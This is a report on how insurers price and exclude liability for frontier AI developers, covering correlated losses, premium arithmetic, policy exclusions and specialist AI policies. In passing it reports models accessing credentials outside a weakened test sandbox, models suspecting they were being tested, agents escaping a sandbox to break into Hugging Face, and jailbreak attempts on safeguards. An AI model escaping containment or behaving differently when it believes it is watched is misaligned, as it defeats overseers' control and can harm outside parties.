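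The comparison has limits, because everyone noticed these failures immediately. A model that gives wrong answers keeps working, and its errors may build up for weeks. The resulting claims would often be for injuries or bad advice, so a waiting period for lost income would not reduce them, and they could keep arriving for years. But a faulty model would be easier to fix than the CrowdStrike update, because the developer can restore the old version on its own computers, without anyone having to visit 8.5 million machines.

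### Reasons to expect fewer claims

Some people in the insurance industry think warnings about AI losses are overblown and partly a way to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Kalinich and Trout both work for businesses that would benefit from those sales. But Martin Eling, an insurance professor who co-wrote the cyber study with Biener, reached a similar conclusion to theirs. He found that insurers could manage AI errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures affecting many organisations at once were much harder to insure, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

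Being able to switch models may not protect every customer if a large developer fails. Trout and colleagues write that most companies building products on AI models keep a backup from another developer ready, but give no figures. A backup is very useful in an outage. But if a developer with a quarter of the market fails, its customers will all turn to the other developers at once, and those developers may not have enough computing power to serve everyone. Leung and colleagues also warn that a backup has to work in practice.

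Switching does less to prevent losses from wrong answers, because a business has to discover the fault first. The pharmacy in the earlier example had no reason to switch, because its model kept running all week.

A stronger objection is that the same fault does different amounts of damage in different businesses. A model that is bad at converting units could be dangerous for a pharmacy but harmless for a firm that uses it to write advertisements. Leung and colleagues say that losses from false answers are often independent across deployments. Trout and colleagues think the risk of accumulated losses is currently low or manageable, because businesses mostly use AI for narrow tasks. They expect this to change quickly as businesses give agents more important work.

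The evidence so far favours this objection. Hundreds of millions of people and many businesses have used the same few models since 2023, and no single fault is known to have produced thousands of large claims. But such an event might happen once in 50 or 100 years, so an insurer can learn very little from a few years without one.

### Low limits and the developer's own policy

Insurers can also restrict what they pay. Trout and colleagues describe exclusions and low limits as blunt but effective ways to control accumulated losses, and Eling recommends narrow cover and conservative limits. When insurers extend existing policies to AI, they usually set a lower limit for AI losses or attach conditions, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance research group. If each of the 10,000 policies in the earlier example paid at most $100,000 for an AI loss, the insurer's maximum loss would fall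 from $10 billion to $1 billion. Its customers would bear the other $9 billion, and liability caps would prevent them from recovering much of it from the developer.

An insurer can also cover isolated AI failures and exclude shared ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but not "widespread" ones. Chubb also warns customers that greater reliance on suppliers may make AI losses more correlated. Such an exclusion can be hard to apply. If an agent gives a customer the wrong advice, the fault may lie in the developer's model or in how the business set it up. Trout and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to tell which without detailed technical records.

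Insurers can sensibly exclude failures of the developer's model from a policy for a pharmacy or an engineering firm. In the developer's own policy, that exclusion would remove the main risk the developer wants to insure. The developer's insurers therefore have to rely much more on low limits, which leave the developer with less cover than it needs.

### Modelling a failure that has not happened

Before the 1990s, insurers had only a rough idea of what a major hurricane might cost them. They now use catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate many thousands of possible disasters and calculate what an insurer would pay in each. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have developed similar scenarios for cyberattacks and cloud outages. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, expect insurers to start modelling a single flaw in a widely used AI platform.

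Such a model would need to estimate how often a serious fault occurs, which customers it reaches, how many of them suffer a loss, and how much their policies pay. The table shows two versions of one scenario for an insurer with 10,000 policies. The percentages are invented, but none is obviously unreasonable.

| Assumption | Milder case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholders that use the developer's models | 27 per cent | 40 per cent |
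| Of those, share using the faulty version | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Of those, share using it for the affected task | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Of those, share that make a claim | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Number of claims | 135 | 1,920 |
| Cost at $1 million each | $135 million | $1.92 billion |

Each assumption changes by a factor of three or less, but the total cost changes by a factor of 14. The table also does not show how often such a fault would occur, which is probably harder to estimate than any of the percentages.

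Insurers could narrow this range somewhat, and quite cheaply, by asking customers which models they use and for what. Reinsurers could require insurers to report the answers. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could also share data on how much each insured business uses their models, updated more often than an annual questionnaire.

Other parts of the problem need new research. Agents from different companies increasingly deal with one another, and errors can spread between them in ways that tests of a single agent would not reveal. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full time. The models also change every few months, so an insurer that measured its exposure in January might have to start again by summer.

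## Claude Mythos and the difficulty of pricing a new model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, citing a large increase in capabilities. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company feared criminals would use it for cyberattacks. Underwriters therefore could not simply open an account to test how the model behaved.

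Anthropic gave access to Mythos to organisations that protect important software. *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, but no insurers. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. Many governments had no access. Germany's cybersecurity agency was discussing Mythos with Anthropic but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and published its findings, but could not say whether Mythos could successfully attack well-defended systems.

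In June, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a report on what this meant for insurers. Ed Pocock, its global head of cyber security, calls models with restricted distribution a fourth category. The first three were models anyone could download with the code behind them, models anyone could download without that code, and models that developers kept on their own computers and sold access to widely. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock said (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*).

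Insurers cover the makers of new medicines without testing the drugs themselves, because they can read the results of clinical trials. The British institute's tests could serve a similar purpose, although Gallagher Re wants many more independent testers to have access. Anthropic's own insurers may also have seen confidential test results.

Restricting access to a model can also make it cheaper to insure, because a few dozen security teams are likely to bring far fewer claims against Anthropic than the general public would.

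### Access since April

The table shows how access to Mythos and its successors changed over the year.

| Date in 2026 | Models | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone (Fable), approved partners (Mythos) |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended | Nobody |
| 1 July | Fable 5 restored | Everyone |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Approved partners |
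| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Everyone (Fable), organisations that pass checks (Mythos) |

Gallagher Re's *News & Insights* page dates the report 9 June, the day Anthropic made much of this technology public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead. Testing Fable 5 could therefore teach an underwriter a lot about the risk of defamation or bad financial advice from Mythos 5, but very little about its skill at cyberattacks.

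Access to the restricted models also widened. Project Glasswing was expanding to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

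Outside testers still need the developer's permission. Anthropic did not let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute was back among the testers for the 5.2 models, along with the evaluation groups METR and Frontier Design.

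### How an underwriter builds a premium

Even with full access, an underwriter has to turn test results into a price. Insurers usually start by multiplying the number of claims they expect in a year (frequency) by the average cost of a claim (severity). They then add their expenses, profit and a charge for uncertainty.

Suppose an underwriter is pricing a developer's policy with a $50 million limit. Four ordinary claims a year, averaging $250,000 each, would cost $1 million. There is also a small chance of a severe claim that would cost the insurer $40 million. Expenses and profit take 30 per cent of the premium, so the underwriter divides the expected cost of claims by 0.7 to set the premium.

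| Yearly chance of the severe claim | Its expected cost | Expected cost of all claims | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $40,000 | $1.04 million | $1.49 million |
| 1 in 100 | $400,000 | $1.4 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 20 | $2 million | $3 million | $4.29 million |

If the underwriter thinks these three chances are equally plausible, the average chance is about 2 per cent and the premium is $2.59 million. The most pessimistic estimate accounts for 82 per cent of the severe claim's expected cost, so the price depends mainly on how seriously the underwriter takes it. A cautious underwriter might charge the full $4.29 million. The extra $1.7 million would be what Pocock calls "loading for uncertainty". Insurers would also need to charge for the capital they hold to cover a possible $40 million loss.

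Mistakes about ordinary claims matter much less. If there were five a year instead of four, the premium should have been about $360,000 higher, and the insurer would soon notice the extra claims. It would learn much more slowly how likely a severe claim is. After five years without one, an underwriter who began with the three equally plausible estimates should reduce the premium by only about 5 per cent.

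### Benchmarks and the way models fail

Developers usually publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Gallagher Re argues that these scores measure how well a model performs, but insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether the same failure would affect many customers at once.

High scores also make models hard to tell apart. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives two examples from the report: Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95 per cent on a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98 per cent on a programming test. Neither score measures what a wrong answer would cost. A model that makes many harmless mistakes could be cheaper to insure than one that makes a few mistakes about drug doses.

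Developers can also train models on the benchmark questions, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. People can ask a chatbot an effectively unlimited range of questions, so no fixed test can cover them all.

The number of users makes rare failures hard to measure. Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a model and find no dangerous answers. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, 900 million conversations a week, about one for each user ChatGPT had in June 2026, could still produce up to about 270,000 dangerous answers. Most would probably hurt nobody, but a few could lead to death claims.

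Gallagher Re wants tests of how often models make things up, how consistent their decisions are and how they behave after updates, according to Global Reinsurance. Some of this testing is affordable. One broad set of tests, run by the company Artificial Analysis, cost just under $5,000 for the model Claude Opus 4.6, which is trivial next to a $2 million premium. Designing tests whose results predict claims is much harder.

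Gallagher Re has a commercial interest in solving this problem. It arranges reinsurance, and Rosanes reports that earlier in 2026 the firm identified AI liability insurance as the next major area of growth. But it also admits that insurers cannot yet price this cover well, which runs against its interest in promoting it.

### What the developer knows

A developer has its own test results, records of past failures and complaints from users, while an underwriter mostly sees what the developer chooses to share. Trout and colleagues warn that this could cause adverse selection. They describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The models were similarly capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because some companies had much better safeguards. An underwriter who judged those developers by their models' capabilities would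 have missed the difference in safeguards.

Suppose two developers want the policy in the earlier example. The careful one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of the severe claim and the careless one has a 1-in-20 chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both the average price, $2.89 million. The careful developer knows that its risk justifies only $1.49 million, so it may decline. If it does, the insurer is left with the careless developer, whose expected claims alone cost $3 million. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so losing one careful customer could remove much of an insurer's business in this market.

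A careful developer could avoid this by showing the insurer its internal tests, but may worry that the same documents would help people suing it. Trout and colleagues write that companies sometimes bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and that this has happened in cyber insurance.

Developers do not fully understand their own models either. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A developer could therefore tell its insurer everything it knows and still give the wrong impression of the model.

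### New models within a policy year

If an insurer had sold Anthropic a 12-month policy on 7 April 2026, it would have been covering a fourth generation of Mythos by mid-November. The insurer might have priced the policy when about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, but two months later anyone could use a model of the same class.

The models' behaviour changed quickly too. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. An underwriter who relied on the first figure might have been overcharging by November. But Anthropic designed the tests to tempt the models, so these percentages do not measure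 how often the models would behave this way when working for customers.

Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and customers would probably give agents more important work.

Tracey-Lee Kus, who runs Aon's Global Broking Centre, described a similar problem in cyber insurance. Insurers set prices from past claims and sell 12-month policies, assuming they will have time to observe a change and respond. She said historical data had become "insufficient" with AI (Insurance Times, 2026).

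An insurer could sell three-month policies, or require the developer to report each new model and accept a new price. This would protect the insurer, but the developer might lose its cover just as it released the model it was most worried about.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Road-safety researchers count deaths per mile driven, because the death count alone does not show whether driving is getting safer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, tried to build a similar measure for AI, and Trout and colleagues' report includes the results.

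The company built an index of incidents from a public database of AI incidents, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, Anthropic's disclosures about harmful content and banned accounts, and lawsuits over generative AI. It compared this with an index of usage built from the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text models processed, and businesses' spending on access to models. It set each source to 1 in 2023, or its first year with data, and averaged them, counting business spending twice.

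From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100 per cent a year and usage by roughly 350 per cent. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, a ratio of 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80 per cent. The company recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two sources each time, and it fell in all but one case. The exception left out both the public database and the lawsuits, and Trout and colleagues attribute it partly to missing data for 2023.

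They acknowledge that they have only three years of data, and that the incident index mixes lawsuits with harmful content that the companies blocked before it did any damage. Journalists may also stop reporting AI failures as these become routine, which would make the technology look safer than it is. Counting blocked content makes the technology look more dangerous, because a company that gets better at catching misuse records more of it.

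The only comparison within one company is less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 per cent. Incidents per use have probably fallen, but this evidence does not justify cutting a premium by 80 per cent.

An insurer's losses also depend on how many claims it pays, and the incident index nearly quadrupled in two years. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest linking premiums to usage.

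Trout and colleagues also think the worst losses are getting larger. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, Wolf River Electric was suing Google over lost contracts, and families were suing OpenAI over deaths. Trout and colleagues think each death case could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite research that found models' capabilities were improving faster than their reliability and safety. Their most vivid example is Mythos, which can find serious weaknesses in every major operating system and could do enormous damage if its safeguards failed.

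These examples are weaker evidence than a record of paid claims would be. With four times as many incidents, the largest is likely to be bigger even if the typical incident is no worse than before. An insurer would still have to pay for the largest incident, whatever the reason for its size.

A model with fewer ordinary failures can still be more expensive to insure if its severe failures are larger. If ordinary claims in the earlier example fell from four a year to one, but the chance of the $40 million claim rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, the premium would rise from $2 million to $3.21 million.

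### Using tests in place of claims records

Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re has asked whether insurers should price AI liability by studying lawsuits or by stress-testing customers' systems, according to The Royal Gazette. Trout and colleagues favour testing, because years of claims data would describe models that nobody uses any more. In simplified form, their formula is:

premium = (severity × probability × usage × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

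The adjustments cover the system's safeguards, the industry that uses it and the risk of correlated losses. Audits would check the safeguards and the company's management. Tests under normal conditions would show how often the system fails, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it fail, would help estimate how bad a failure could be. Some of these tests would be repeated every few months. Trout and colleagues designed most of this for businesses that use AI, but an insurer could adapt it for developers.

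Usage is the easiest part, because a developer already counts its users and their requests. It could report the totals every month and pay a premium that rises with them. The insurer would then not have to guess in January how many users a chatbot would have in December.

Tests under normal conditions can also give useful estimates of common failures. If a model makes a false accusation in 10 out of 10,000 test conversations, the underwriter has a reasonable idea of how often it does so. The underwriter must still estimate how many accusations would lead to lawsuits and what courts would award.

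Red-teaming is much less useful for setting a maximum loss. Trout and colleagues say that it "bounds the upper end" of severity, but testers can report only the worst failure they found, and a more skilled or patient attacker might find a worse one.

Fable 5 shows that good test results can give insurers little reassurance. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. The British institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the release, the American government said there was a risk that people could bypass the safeguards and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July. It described the problem as potentially a narrow jailbreak, so the testers may have been right that no universal one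 existed. But an underwriter reading their results would not have expected the suspension.

#### Evidence from cyber and nuclear insurance

Cyber insurers already use technical tests, and some give discounts of up to 25 per cent to customers with excellent security. Trout and colleagues point out that the most successful quarter of large American cyber insurers had loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims and related costs) averaging 29 per cent below the market's over eight years. But they ranked the insurers by that same ratio, so the top group was bound to beat the market, and some of its members may just have been lucky.

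A survey of German businesses is more informative. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent among insured businesses and by about 250 per cent across the economy. Insurers' security requirements may explain part of the difference, but businesses that buy cyber insurance may already have been more careful.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because insurers had to price rare and very severe accidents. Trout and colleagues write that insurers were doing this with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s at the latest, despite having very little data. Nuclear insurers have also long used engineers' safety reports to set premiums, which differ by up to about 40 per cent between plants.

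Insurers cannot easily tell whether they priced such a rare event accurately. Suppose they cover 70 reactors for ten years and see one serious accident. The chance of that result is 35 per cent if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per reactor each year, and 23 per cent if it is 1 in 300. A premium less than a third of what it should have been could therefore look about right. American law also capped the liability of nuclear operators, so insurers did not have to price the largest possible claims.

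Insurers have been willing to cover nuclear reactors on the basis of inspections and engineering judgement, but a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, and inspectors can return to it every year. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an AI system, releasing it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about 50 years for a nuclear plant. The shorter cycle should help insurers quickly correct mistakes about ordinary failures. It will help less with severe failures, because they are rare and the developer may have replaced the model long before a court decides how much the developer owes.

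## AI exclusions and specialist AI policies

Insurers that cannot price AI losses confidently can exclude them from ordinary policies or insure them separately with a low limit. Since mid-2025, many insurers have prepared exclusions, and a few have begun to sell separate cover.

### The standard exclusions

Most American insurers build their general liability policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, and insurers could add them to policies from January 2026. There are three versions:

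- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy that some companies buy for harm caused by their products or finished work.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images, audio, video or code. Verisk took the definition from existing government sources, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

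All three forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to National Law Review, an insurer relying on this phrase may not need to show that AI was the only cause. A builder who used a chatbot for one cost estimate might therefore lose cover for a later claim about the whole job, though the builder could argue that the estimate had nothing to do with the claim. A frontier AI developer could rarely argue that generative AI was unrelated, because it is the developer's main product. With CG 40 47 attached, the developer's general liability policy would still pay if a visitor slipped in the lobby, but probably not if a chatbot's advice injured someone.

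W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a broader "absolute" exclusion for directors-and-officers, errors-and-omissions, and fiduciary policies (fiduciary policies cover mistakes in running employees' benefit plans). It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that it applies to the development of AI, a company's policies on AI, and its failure to notice that someone else's material is AI-generated. Leung and colleagues list a separate Berkley exclusion for general liability.

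Berkley also defines AI more broadly than Verisk does. Reuters' *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) suggests that even a statistical model might meet Berkley's definition. A bank's credit-scoring program, which produces a number rather than text, could fall under Berkley's exclusion but probably not under Verisk's.

#### One claim under each exclusion

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a pharmacist sold fake medicine, and one of them believes it and attacks him. The pharmacist sues the developer for $6 million, of which $4 million is for his injuries and $2 million for defamation. The table assumes that the policies would otherwise have covered the claim.

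| Exclusion | Policy it changes | Injuries ($4 million) | Defamation ($2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | General liability | Covered | Covered |
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Covered | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products policy | Excluded | Unaffected, because general liability covers it |
| Berkley's absolute exclusion | Errors and omissions | Excluded | Excluded |

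CG 40 48 costs the developer less in this case because most of the damages are for the injuries. It would cost far more in a case like Wolf River Electric's $110 million suit against Google, which is entirely about a false statement.

Berkley's exclusion could also remove cover for a second lawsuit. If the developer's share price fell after the attack and shareholders accused its executives of overstating the chatbot's safety, their claim would arise from the development of AI. Nearly any shareholder suit about a frontier AI developer's main business could be excluded for the same reason.

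Insurers can sometimes refuse a claim even when a policy has no AI exclusion. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises companies to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or contractual liability, because insurers have made little use of the new AI exclusions so far. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances deny a developer directors-and-officers cover because of a safety problem reported within the company.

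### Filing an exclusion and using it

American insurers generally have to file the wording of standard policies with state regulators before using it. According to Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage searched these filings up to 31 July 2026. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them already in force, compared with none in mid-2025.

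Trades Coverage counted its 2,369 records state by state, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states can account for 40 of them. The records came from 49 states and the District of Columbia, an average of 47 in each, so a few dozen insurers could have produced them all. The records also don't show how many policies contain an exclusion, because a filing allows an insurer to use the wording but doesn't require it to.

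A spokesman for American International Group (AIG) told the Wall Street Journal that the company automatically adopts ISO's standard forms, and called this common practice in the industry. According to AI Central, AIG had earlier told the Illinois regulator that claims over generative AI would "likely increase over time", but that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions. Chubb also has the option to use the Verisk forms.

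Insurers had seldom used their new exclusions by June 2026, industry sources told Insurance Insider for *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026). They gave competition as one reason, since liability insurance was getting cheaper and an insurer that offered less cover than its rivals risked losing customers. But Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to quickly add some form of AI exclusion to most types of policy.

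None of this reveals much about developers' own policies. An underwriter can decide customer by customer whether to add an exclusion, and would probably start with companies that make AI models, so exclusions could be rare overall but common in developers' policies. Large and unusual risks often go to "surplus lines" insurers, which usually do not have to file their policy wording. Trades Coverage's count leaves out nearly all of that market.

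Insurers may also disagree about whether the Verisk forms apply to AI agents. One senior British underwriter told Insurance Insider that the forms address chatbots and generative AI but do not effectively exclude agents. Insurers could fairly reply that the wording includes agents, since most run on a model that creates text or code. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for agents, which would remove the doubt.

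### Marsh's letter and the insurers' case

In October 2026, Nick Studer of Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He said exclusions would make cover less certain and cause more disputes, and that Marsh would recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

Later that month, Studer argued that some AI risks are versions of risks insurers already cover, and that it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the chain of causes behind a loss, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. If a delivery van hits a cyclist, for example, AI might have planned the route, scheduled the driver's shift and written the maintenance log. An insurer with a broad exclusion could argue over each of these before paying an ordinary motor claim.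 Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, added that there had been "very limited claim activity to date".

Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, defends exclusions. He told Insurance Journal that insurers take on risk in return for a premium, and if underwriters cannot exclude a risk they were not paid for, "they might just walk away". National Law Review similarly calls exclusions a middle ground between covering AI losses without charging for them and refusing to insure businesses that use AI.

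Lawsuits give insurers a reason to act before they have paid many claims. A study by the broker Gallagher found that AI-related suits rose by 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025, and by 137 per cent in 2025 alone. The number was low to begin with, and many of the suits concern patents or copyright, which general liability policies mostly do not cover. But liability claims can take years to reach an insurer, so Doyle's observation that claims have been limited is only mildly reassuring.

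Marsh and Verisk both have a commercial interest in the argument. Marsh represents companies that buy insurance and would have to explain the exclusions to them, while Verisk sells its forms to insurers.

Marsh has the better argument when a business merely uses AI. Such a business pays for protection against ordinary accidents, and should not lose it because software played a small part in one. The argument is much weaker for a frontier AI developer. When a model's answer causes the harm, nobody has to separate AI from the other causes of the loss, so an exclusion would produce few disputes and remove most of the cover the developer needs. Lam's case is also weaker for developers, because a policy that excludes claims about their models is, for those claims, little better than an insurer withdrawing. Marsh acknowledged in its letter that AI agents and autonomous decisions create "genuinely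 novel exposures" that brokers, insurers and clients must work on together.

### How customers' exclusions affect developers

Exclusions in other companies' policies can also add to the claims a developer faces. Suppose a gym uses a developer's model to write exercise plans, and a dangerous plan injures a member, resulting in $3 million in damages. The gym has $200,000 of its own and a general liability policy with a $2 million limit.

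If the policy covers the injury, the member can recover up to $2.2 million from the gym and its insurer. The member may decide that the remaining $800,000 is not worth a long fight with a large technology company. If the policy contains CG 40 47, the member can recover only $200,000 from the gym, leaving $2.8 million to seek from the developer. The liability cap in the gym's contract would not bind the member.

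Presenters at an industry event noted that the filed definitions do not separate a business's own AI tools from services it buys, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. A gym that bought its model from someone else is therefore treated the same as one that built its own.

Larger customers may try to pass their losses on to developers by contract. *Rogue AI*, by the law firm Hunton, urges companies to press their suppliers for a clear division of AI liabilities. A bank that has lost its own cover could ask the developer for a higher liability cap, or for an indemnity, which is a promise to pay certain losses on the bank's behalf. A developer that agreed would take on a risk that the bank's insurer had dropped.

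This effect is limited because an insurer pursuing subrogation has experienced lawyers, while an uninsured gym may not be able to afford to sue the developer. Exclusions could therefore lead to fewer claims from small customers but more from injured outsiders.

Second, courts have so far tended to blame the business that used the AI. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount its chatbot invented. Insurance Insider contrasts that decision with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial after ChatGPT falsely linked a man to embezzlement. If other courts follow the Georgia ruling, more lawsuits against developers might mainly raise legal costs. But neither case involved a physical injury, and juries may be less forgiving of a developer when someone has been hurt.

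Cyber policies have changed less. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The law firm Stewarts writes in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a victim's cyber policy would typically cover such an attack whether a person or a program carried it out, and that insurers have not widely adopted AI exclusions that would remove this cover. Brokers would probably resist such exclusions fiercely.

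The developer in such a case has weaker protection than the victim. Stewarts explains that the developer's own cyber policy will not automatically cover an attack on someone else, and that its errors-and-omissions policy generally requires a claim that the company did something wrong. An attack by an agent that acted on its own, outside the developer's systems, may not clearly fall under either policy.

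### Four specialist policies

Munich Re bears the risk on its AI policies itself, although it can share that risk with others. The other three companies compared here, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla and Testudo, are start-ups with expertise in AI. They design and sell policies on behalf of established insurers, which provide the capacity and pay the claims. Testudo's backers are Apollo, Atrium and QBE, and Armilla's include Chaucer and Axis Capital.

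#### Munich Re

Munich Re has sold its aiSure product since 2018. Leung and colleagues explain that the buyer gives its customers a performance guarantee, which Munich Re backs. A software company might promise a bank that its program will catch 95 per cent of fraudulent payments. If the program catches only 90 per cent, the software company compensates the bank and Munich Re reimburses the company. The premium rises with the volume of business covered, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports help Munich Re notice early if several guarantees are failing.

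This works well when a model is used for one measurable task. A frontier AI developer would find it harder to use, because people ask a general-purpose model to do thousands of things. The developer could guarantee the model's performance on one task for one customer, but that would not cover a lawsuit over a death or a pirated book.

#### The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

AIUC, whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, combines insurance with testing. It has written a standard with 50 requirements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The company tests and red-teams an applicant's system, scores it against the standard, and issues a certificate if it passes. The applicant names the three to five risks that worry it most, and AIUC and its partner insurers use the score when they write the policy.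 The voice-AI company ElevenLabs bought cover for risks including false answers and leaked data.

AIUC sells to AI companies so that they can protect their business customers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC earns money when applicants buy cover, which gives it a reason to certify them, but its partner insurers would lose money if it certified unsafe systems.

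#### Armilla and Testudo

Armilla advertises the widest range of triggers. Armilla AI (2026) lists financial losses from false or worsening answers, defamation, leaked secrets, agents' mistakes, damage to other people's property, and investigations under AI laws. The policy includes traditional general liability cover and pays before the customer's other policies do. Each policy includes an independent certification of the customer's AI system, and Armilla says it has drawn on more than 500 evaluations.

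Testudo's policy pays legal costs and damages when a third party sues over something an AI system generated. It launched with a limit of $8.5 million for American companies, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. Atrium and QBE later joined the insurers behind it, and the limit rose to $9.25 million.

The table compares what the four companies advertise. Insurers rarely publish full policy wordings, so the row on losses outside the cover is inferred from how each product works and is not a complete list of exclusions.

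| | Munich Re | AIUC | Armilla | Testudo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model performs worse than guaranteed | Failures the buyer has chosen to insure, such as false answers or leaked data | Wide range of model and agent errors | Third-party claim over AI output |
| Intended buyer | Companies that guarantee an AI system's performance | AI companies with business customers | Start-ups, technology platforms and large businesses | Businesses using generative AI |
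| Testing | Regular performance reports | Audit against 50 requirements, with red-teaming | Independent certification | Risk scoring |
| Outside the cover | Harm unrelated to the guarantee | Risks the buyer did not choose | Fines that the law does not let insurers pay | The buyer's own losses |
| Highest limit | $50 million | $50 million | $25 million | $9.25 million |

The companies reported these limits themselves. The limits are maximums, so many customers will get less. A Munich Re spokesman gave the Journal the company's $50 million figure in October 2026. AIUC announced its limit when it launched in July 2025, and Leung and colleagues still listed it in June 2026. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.

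If a company could buy all four policies at their highest limits, it would have $134.25 million of cover, less than half of OpenAI's reported maximum cover and about 9 per cent of Anthropic's copyright settlement. It could not use the whole amount for one claim.

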